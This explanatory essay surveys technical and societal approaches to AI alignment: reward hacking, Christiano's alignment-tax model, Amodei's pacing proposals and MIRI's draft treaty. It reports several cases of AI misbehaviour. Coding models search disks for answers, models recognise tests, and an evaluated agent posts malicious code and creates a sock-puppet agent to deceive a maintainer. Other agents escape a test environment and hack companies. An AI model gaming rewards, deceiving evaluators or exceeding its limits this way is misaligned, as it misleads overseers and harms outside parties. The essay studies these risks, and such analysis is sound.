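# Technical and societal solutions to the alignment problem: how they fit together

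## What the alignment problem is, and who does what about it

The alignment problem is how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Developers (the companies and other bodies that train advanced models) don't write out a modern system's behaviour line by line. They choose a goal or a way of scoring, and training then produces behaviour that scores well. The problem arises because that behaviour can differ from what was intended. Proposed remedies are broadly either technical or societal. Technical measures change the AI system or the tools people use to test and monitor it, while societal measures change the rules, incentives, institutions or habits of the people who build, use and oversee AI.

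The worry is much older than the systems it now applies to. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. One of his examples was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The machinery works exactly as programmed, and the owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

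The owner is ruined only if the machine's purpose is wrong and nobody intervenes in time. People who quote the warning tend to leave out the second condition. Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no information from them about his body's position. An off switch is little use to an overseer who doesn't know when to press it. The best evidence in 1960 came from checkers programs, which could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice.

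Current definitions keep Wiener's idea but raise the question of whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. A system that gets a sum wrong because the arithmetic is too hard therefore has a capability problem, while one that can do the sum but gives a false total because false totals score better is misaligned. The humans in the definition may be the developer, the user, some community or society as a whole. An assistant that helps a burglar plan a break-in is aligned with its user and misaligned with everybody else. Put simply, alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it acts for intend, and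 it often helps to ask which people those are.

### Training, testing, monitoring, and how scores go wrong

*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers may show it good examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests.

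An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations resemble exams. In others, known as red-teaming, people look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour. Neither kind reliably predicts what happens after release, which the same report calls the "evaluation gap", and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Partly because of this gap, developers also monitor models after release. They collect complaints, track performance, block some harmful inputs and outputs with filters, and update the system.

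Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what people wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for cases where a system exploits the reward or the measurement itself. It uses "specification gaming" for the broader problem of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its point. By those definitions, the bottle factory is only gaming its specification, because it does make the bottles. It would be reward hacking if it learned to trip the bottle counter.

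Coding models are a clear modern example. To make a training task, developers copy a public software project as it was before its programmers fixed a bug, then reward the model if its own fix passes hidden tests. If they leave the project's later history in the copy, the model can look up the fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed that history, cut off network access and gave a range of coding models hard tasks. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, in some runs across the entire disk.

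Researchers disagree about what causes reward hacking. Gui regards it as a shortcut that models learn in training environments that leak answers. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models gamed simple grid-world puzzles without any training on them, which the paper takes as a sign that reward hacking follows from optimising any stand-in goal with a capable model. That inference is shaky, because such models have usually had plenty of reinforcement learning on other tasks and may have carried the habit over. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives this explanation some support. It compared two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and the one with the reinforcement learning hacked its rewards substantially more often. The cause matters in practice because careful engineers can fix leaky environments, but if optimising any stand-in goal leads to reward hacking,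 those fixes will never eliminate it and somebody will have to catch the remaining cases later.

### The societal measures

A developer that knows about these faults may still leave them in. David Krueger gave two reasons in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). First, safety is expensive, especially when it requires keeping a human in the loop. Second, protection from the worst outcomes, up to human extinction, is a common good, so no single company has a proper incentive to pay for enough of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices by AI developers and the societies that govern them, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

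Company rules are the measure closest to the engineers, and their main form is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also describes risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary. Outside oversight gives some of the checking to people who don't answer to the developer, such as auditors or government testers. Law can make voluntary practices mandatory, and liability law, which decides who pays for harm, gives companies a financial reason to prevent it. Safety culture is the shared habits by which an organisation notices danger, reports it and acts on it. These habits are harder to write down than rules, and a company can have excellent rules but a weak safety culture.

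International agreement would deal with developers beyond any one government's reach. So far, international work has mostly produced shared analysis. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) refers to two documents, neither of them a treaty: the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which sets out research priorities, and a preliminary assessment of AI's risks and opportunities that a United Nations scientific panel issued in July 2026. Some people in the industry would like governments to go further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wants governments everywhere to make coordination on future AI development a top priority.

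### Seven tasks and one office agent

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent for office work, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Customers will let it read their mail, keep their calendars and pay their invoices. People have to choose the agent's goals, train it, test it, decide whether to release it, watch it in use, respond when it fails and compensate anyone it harms.

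The developer's product and policy staff normally choose the goals, within legal limits, and each customer then adds its own instructions. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether the agent may hold back a payment that looks fraudulent, or lie to a supplier about why a payment is late. To choose well, the staff need to hear from customers and from the suppliers, who never agreed to deal with a machine.

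Engineers who train an agent need goals they can score, and it is easier to score whether the invoice queue is empty than whether the agent dealt with the invoices properly. An agent rewarded for an empty queue may learn to mark awkward invoices as duplicates. An engineer who spots this needs time and money from managers to build a better score. That time and money are part of what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with the best unsafe one.

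The developer's evaluation staff test the agent, sometimes with outside evaluators. Both need the engineers to tell them what the agent earned reward for, since that is the obvious place to look for tricks. Outside evaluators also need access to the agent and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. The technology news site The Decoder describes an Anthropic proposal that would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator.

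These early tasks are connected. In the coding work that Gui describes, developers use automatic tests as a proxy for the goal and reward the model for passing them, then use the same kind of test to evaluate the finished model. An environment that lets the model pass without meeting the goal can therefore spoil the training and also hide the damage from the testers.

Executives decide whether to release a system, and they need the test results in a form they can act on. Ideally this is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They also need some assurance that a rival won't take the market while they wait, which nobody inside the company can give them but a government possibly could. In June 2026 Amodei proposed giving governments the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should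 block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas on regulation and economic disruption as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

Once the agent is in use, the developer's monitoring staff watch for patterns across customers, while each customer's employees see the individual payments. An accounts clerk can tell that a particular invoice was genuine, but only the developer can see that the same mistake is happening in forty offices. So the developer needs complaints from the clerk, and the clerk needs records of the agent's actions that a non-specialist can read. The clerk also has to check the agent's work, and may not, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without enough scrutiny.

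When the agent fails, the customer switches it off and the developer withdraws or retrains it. Both need to find out early, which depends on some employee being willing to report the problem. A developer can withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that training produces). Regulators also need prompt reports so they can warn other customers. According to The Decoder, the Anthropic proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident.

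Courts and insurers handle compensation, and the company that a contract or a judge holds responsible ultimately pays it. Suppose the agent wrote off a genuine invoice and a small supplier then missed its payroll. To decide who pays, a court needs the agent's records, the customer's instructions and the developer's test results, because the loss may have come from a badly chosen goal, a careless customer or a defect that the testers had already found. If nobody kept those documents, the supplier may well bear the loss. The threat of liability also affects earlier decisions, since a manager who expects to be billed for bad payments has a reason to fund the engineer's better score.

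The developer pays most of the people who work on the first five tasks. This is partly convenient, because they know the system best, but it also means that one commercial deadline can put pressure on all of them at the same time.

### What would count as a solution

How much of this has to go right depends on what "solving" the problem means. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, works through the question for superintelligent AI agents, meaning ones vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. The failure to escape is loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith then distinguishes three ways of not failing:

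- People *avoid* the problem if they don't build superintelligent agents at all. That was still the position when Carlsmith wrote.
- They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely draw on the agents' main abilities. They might use them only for mathematical research, say, or only in extremely restrictive surroundings.
- They *solve* it if they build the agents, keep control, gain the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get the agents to do the most valuable things they are capable of.

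Avoiding and handling the problem don't necessarily mean giving up the benefits, since narrower AI or other tools might provide them more slowly. If nothing else provides them, Carlsmith calls the result "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

The office agent is nowhere near superintelligent, but the same choices exist on its scale. The company can decline to sell it, sell a version that drafts payments for a clerk to approve, or sell one that can safely manage a customer's bank account unsupervised. Declining requires no engineering, but it achieves little if a competitor sells a worse agent the following month. The unsupervised version requires the most engineering. So when one person calls alignment a technical problem and another calls it a political one, they may have different outcomes in mind.

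Solving the problem in this sense also achieves less than the word "solving" suggests. Carlsmith acknowledges that one developer could do it while a rival's rogue system is already loose, or with a method too demanding to keep using in a race. The definition leaves out "permanent safety", a guarantee against ever losing control later, and "complete alignment", in which AI systems fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. It also excludes deliberate abuse, such as a dictator ordering an AI general to invade a neighbour, because the dictator is still in control of the AI.

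There are four competing views on how to divide the work between technical and societal measures. The first, set out in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, is that good technical work makes the social problem small, because people need little coordination to choose a safe system that costs about the same as an unsafe one. The second is that society must first slow or stop AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing it so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The third is that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and software, so nobody can judge it by examining the model alone. The fourth is that alignment depends on who sets the goals, since a system that faithfully serves one group may do so at the expense of another.

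## The view that good technical work makes the social problem small

Society has to coordinate against unsafe AI only if unsafe AI has some advantage. If a safe system does the same job at the same cost, even a careless company has no reason to refuse it, so nobody needs to negotiate a treaty or enforce one. Paul Christiano's essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* uses this observation to argue for ambitious technical work. Christiano later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The copy of the essay republished on the website Arbital is undated, but Christiano last edited the index page of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016) on 2 February 2016, so the essay probably dates from about then or a little earlier.

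Christiano expects any solution to need both technical and social progress, but he thinks strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. How much it can make up depends on how good the technical solution is, which he measures with two quantities.

### Efficiency, safety and the alignment tax

A system is efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with the technology available at the time. Its efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do the task divided by its own cost, so a system that costs twice as much as the cheapest is 50% efficient. A system is safe if it applies its efforts the way its users would want. Christiano measures safety as the expected fraction of the system's output that goes to the user. The rest goes to any other goals the system pursues.

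A "system" can include people, such as the office agent together with a clerk who approves every payment. The pair may be very safe, but their efficiency falls as the software gets cheaper. If the software handles a batch of invoices for $1 and the clerk's checking adds $9, the pair is 10% efficient. Once the software costs 10 cents, the pair is about 1% efficient, although the clerk does the same work. Christiano concludes that in the long run an efficient system must need almost no human labour, which rules out close supervision as a cheap way to make it safe.

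*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) describes the alignment tax as the cost of insisting on aligned systems. One way to measure this tax is to compare the efficiency of safe and unsafe systems. If the best safe system is 90% as efficient as the unsafe one, it costs about 11% more for the same work, and if it is 10% as efficient, it costs ten times as much. Technical work lowers the tax, while societal measures persuade or force people to pay it, so better technical work reduces the need for persuasion and force.

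A tax may arise because some goals are easier to build into a machine than others. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano suggests that developers may become especially good at building systems whose objectives come directly from their experience, as in reinforcement learning, or have some simple explicit form. If human values fit neither description, the most capable systems may optimise simple stand-ins for them, such as an empty invoice queue.

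In Christiano's simple model, output rises in proportion to efficiency and is split between the user and the system's other goals. A user who cares only about returns will therefore prefer a fully efficient unsafe system whenever the share it leaves them is larger than the safe system's efficiency. If the safe system is 90% efficient, the unsafe one is better for that user only if it diverts less than a tenth of its output. If the safe system is 10% efficient, the unsafe one could divert 80% of its output to purposes the user didn't choose and still leave them with twice as much as the safe one would.

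Some people would choose the unsafe system for other reasons. Christiano mentions those who share its goals, those who value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, and those who accept a subsidy from either group. A small tax won't change these people's minds, but it limits how far they can get ahead of everyone else.

### Why a tenfold gap is so much worse than a 10% gap

Owners can reinvest what their systems earn, so an advantage compounds. If safe investment grows at rate g and unsafe investment at rate h, the ratio of unsafe to safe investment is multiplied by e^((h−g)t) after t years. The table assumes that growth rates are proportional to efficiency, and its last column assumes that unsafe investment starts at 1% of the total.

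| Safe growth a year | Unsafe growth a year | Shift in the ratio over ten years | Time for unsafe investment to reach half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.4% | 4% | about 1,150 years |
| 4% | 8% | 49% | about 115 years |
| 4% | 40% | 37-fold | about 13 years |
| 7.7% | 77% | 1,000-fold | under 7 years |

Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade. The low figure comes from multiplying the average growth rate by ten, and the high figure comes from multiplying the return on other capital investments by ten, which is why the table has a row starting from 7.7%.

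The 10% gap gives unsafe investors an edge of 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. Fairly weak measures could cancel this edge. Christiano expects engineers to prefer projects they think contribute to human welfare, which would make the best safe systems slightly better and unsafe projects slightly harder to carry out. Regulation would need to add only a slight burden, and the most efficient jurisdictions could act without waiting for the rest of the world.

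With a tenfold gap the edge is 36 points, and a rule that 99% of investors obey fails within a generation. Governments would have to stop practically everybody in every country from cheating, while the reward for it kept growing. Christiano compares this to nuclear disarmament and says he would be surprised if it succeeded. He is also wary of the draconian measures that might work. So he thinks there is a good chance society can handle a 10% gap, but that it is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one.

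This is why Christiano recommends aiming for a good technical solution rather than a perfect one. Suppose society's chance of coping is 1% when safe systems are 1% efficient, 10% when they are 10% efficient, 80% when they are 90% efficient, and close to certain when they are fully efficient. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern he expects. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency adds nine points to the chance of success, going from 10% to 90% adds seventy, and going from 90% to full efficiency adds at most twenty. Twenty points would still matter a great deal, so the advice not to aim for perfection only makes sense if the last 10% of efficiency is hard to achieve, or if societal measures can make up for it more easily.

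The arithmetic supports the ranking of the two gaps better than the exact numbers. A company that makes something at a tenth of the usual cost earns enormous returns at first, but once its competitors buy the same system, prices fall and so do the returns. The 37-fold shift assumes this never happens. Christiano also offers no threshold between 10% and tenfold, and the twofold row in the table shows how wide that range is. It would take measurement and more detailed models to find out how large the tax is and whether companies in a race will accept even a small one.

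### What the model assumes about harm

In the model, an unsafe AI diverts some of its output and the user keeps the rest. Christiano acknowledges that many unsafe systems may not fit this, and warns against conclusions that depend too heavily on it. The same average level of safety can describe very different situations. Suppose a million firms run agents that are 95% safe. If each agent diverts a twentieth of its work, the firms have a steady loss that they may well notice. But if all the agents are copies of one AI system with a 5% chance of turning on its users, there is a 95% chance that the firms lose nothing and a 5% chance that they all lose everything. We can learn very little about the second situation from compounding.

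The loss may also fall on people who never bought the system. Krueger imagines a system that earns its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. By Christiano's measure, it is 99.9999% safe. An owner who considered only the money would pay about $1,000 to remove the risk, a millionth of the earnings. But in a population of eight billion, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. About 700,000 such releases would make extinction more likely than not.

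So for catastrophic risks, a company may refuse to accept even a tiny tax voluntarily. I don't think this defeats Christiano's argument, because a tiny tax is also easy for a government to impose. But it does mean that market incentives alone won't ensure that companies adopt even a very good technical solution.

A government or a buyer also has to know which systems are safe. Suppose one developer sells a safe agent for $1.11 and another sells an unsafe one for $1, and both call their products safe. A buyer who can't tell them apart will take the cheaper one. The first developer will then struggle to recover its costs, which makes an 11% tax a serious problem.

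Testing helps less than one would hope, since models can often recognise a test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's own warning that models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's example from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation. To complete a challenge, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. Somebody who saw only the finished task might have recorded a success. A fair estimate of the alignment tax therefore has to include what it takes to show that a system is safe, as well as what it takes to make it safe.

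The third assumption is that the harm comes gradually. If unsafe systems gain 4% on safe ones in a decade, people have time to notice and change course. But influence can build up slowly and then become impossible to take back. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano accepted a comparison between a misaligned system and a bad employee, then imagined ten such employees for every human. He said society might still arrange things so that the machines didn't get what they wanted, but it would have put itself in a really bad position.

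Christiano made an exception for very fast progress in a postscript titled "Foom". If AI went from negligible to radically superhuman in days or weeks, the first developer might take over the world before anybody caught up. The coordination problem would then disappear because there would be nobody left to coordinate with, and safe systems would not need to be as efficient. A developer whose safe system was ten times less efficient would need ten weeks instead of one, which matters only if a competitor is close behind. People who expect such fast progress should care most about raising the efficiency of safe systems from 0.001% to 10%. Christiano thought the scenario unlikely, and he was sceptical that a takeover by an early AI project would be desirable.

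### What Christiano says now

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's board, put Christiano on its own board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these as subjective beliefs, not backed by a model that could produce precise or stable figures.

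They didn't stay stable for long. On 9 November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and one person could do as little to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano said the three-year risk would be something like a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen.

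The one-year figure had therefore more than doubled in about two months. The coin-flip estimate is harder to compare with September's 15%, because it assumes full speed, while the earlier number allowed for the chance that people slow down. His reasons for the change included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

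Observers describe the change differently. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presents Christiano as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have outlined in 2016.

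Much of the change does look like new inputs to the old model, most importantly the size of the gap. By Patel's account, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If so, nobody can offer a reliably safe superintelligent system at all, which is worse than a tenfold gap, and the essay says coordination is then necessary.

The speed of growth also matters because it affects how much time a legislature has to respond. With a 10% gap, the ratio of unsafe to safe investment shifts by about 26% while safe investment grows tenfold. That shift is the same whether the growth takes six months or, at 4% a year, nearly sixty years.

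The Foom exception depends on having no competitor close behind, so a developer can't count on having ten weeks if its work can be stolen. Christiano now expects a developer that paused for safety to risk having its models or methods stolen. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

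Two changes affect the model itself, not just its inputs. First, a takeover is a single, probably irreversible event, so the share of output that users captured the year before is a poor measure of the danger they were in. Second, the size of the gap now depends on the pace of development. Christiano expects that if AI systems automate AI research, the burst of progress will make alignment technically harder and failure more harmful. In the simple model, engineers determine the gap and society deals with whatever is left. But if haste widens the gap, a decision to slow down also helps with the engineering. The essay is consistent with this idea, since one of its social solutions was a cautious project that keeps its lead until somebody finds a safe and efficient design.

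The case for technical work still holds, but it no longer supports leaving the pace of development to the market. Christiano still expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. In Toronto he also said that developers should probably slow down now, until they are able to slow down later.

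## The view that society must first slow or stop AI development

On the second view, slowing AI development matters most, because safety research takes time and AI capabilities are improving too fast to leave enough of it. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but each does worse if it cooperates alone. Technical work can make a model safer, but it can't make competitors slow down, so on this view the time for safety research has to come from laws, treaties or agreements between companies.

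In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to tell how risky a development is, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. In Christiano's model, society deals with whatever disadvantages of safe AI engineers fail to remove. On the view discussed in this section, restraint comes first because engineers won't make AI safe in time without it.

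Some people who hold this view favor pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, while companies go on training and selling models. Others favor a halt, in which nobody trains more capable general-purpose systems until researchers know how to make them safe, which could take decades.

### The letter from AI company staff

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A week later, staff at the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that automated research may speed up AI development until nobody can understand or control the results. Governments and industry may then need to slow development to gain time, but competition discourages any company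 or country from doing so alone.

The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and nobody who signed it promised to slow down.

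Reports of the number of signatories differ because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, including Amodei. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, though Mowshowitz quotes it as expecting pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future".

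The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a September letter that coordinated pacing of AI development was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Amodei's case for pacing

In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions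 of dollars.

When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favors slowing down because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

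The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
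3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step matters to the other two because a company's promise to go slowly is worth little if outsiders cannot see whether the company is keeping it.

### What a speed limit would restrict

The November sequel turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.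 In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) thinks the powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train.

The speed limit would prohibit a company from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. An agency could extend this waiting period substantially. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding.

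Anthropic adopted a shorter version at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its voluntary steps, which Amodei describes as experiments:

- The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, though safety and security staff can use it straight away.
- It has put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved.
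- It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

These steps gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing the pre-training run gains only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown, and describes the figures for the legal waiting period as highly uncertain.

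The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates a longer total wait, 84 days, and is angrier about it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop AI after six more generations of models, with a 14-day wait for each. The total assumes that research stops during each wait, but in practice the company can continue working with its previous model. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 km/h.

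People who agree that companies should slow down also disagree about Amodei's fifth principle. He considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors may approve weak cases, and companies would continue as before with official approval. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 would gain about a year. A cap is cruder than a threshold because it slows careful and careless developers alike, but an auditor can check it without judging whether a model is safe.

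### Should a leading company set the pace?

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want him in charge. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would impose its existing practices on everyone else, and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

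Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills on a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and one on a matching salary would depend on money from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf expects a relationship like Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

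The charge that Amodei wants self-regulation is only partly fair, because even his September essay called on governments to require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. Under the November essay's proposals, the government could also block Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei says, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for these. Karpf's question about salaries is harder to answer, because legally requiring evaluators doesn't by itself make them independent.

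Amodei also argues that it helps to have safety-minded companies at the front. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works best for the market leader. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, sees little benefit in other companies copying both its standards and its speed.

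### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, thinks pacing is far from enough. Its best-known figures, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anybody builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, humanity will die out. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) argues that AI won't stop improving at the human level, and that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It concludes that building such systems would be lethal, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

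The third step, about wrong goals, is the one that concerns alignment. MIRI's technical governance team defends it in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Developers still can't reliably solve easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden outputs or stopping the models from reward hacking.

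The harder alignment problems may appear only once AI systems are so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Engineers normally learn from failures, but with these systems they might not get another chance after the first serious one.

AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones will be more dangerous to rely on before it is solved. They concede that the plan might work if companies became much more cautious, but they would not count on it.

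Amodei and MIRI draw opposite lessons from much the same evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the agents of summer 2026 coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Amodei considers such behaviour useful because researchers can finally study it, while MIRI thinks it shows that developers have failed at the easy stage. These claims could both be true, but Amodei and MIRI also disagree about whether a fix that works on a system people can switch off will still work on one they can't. Examining today's models cannot settle that question.

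The draft treaty also argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because no industry would be allowed to run a comparable risk. A reader who finds MIRI's forecast too gloomy could still accept this argument. But it favours a halt over pacing only if pacing would leave much of the risk in place, which depends on how hard alignment is.

### What a treaty would ban, and how inspectors would check

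Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence. Its rules on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses:

| Operations used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

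The limit is strict enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

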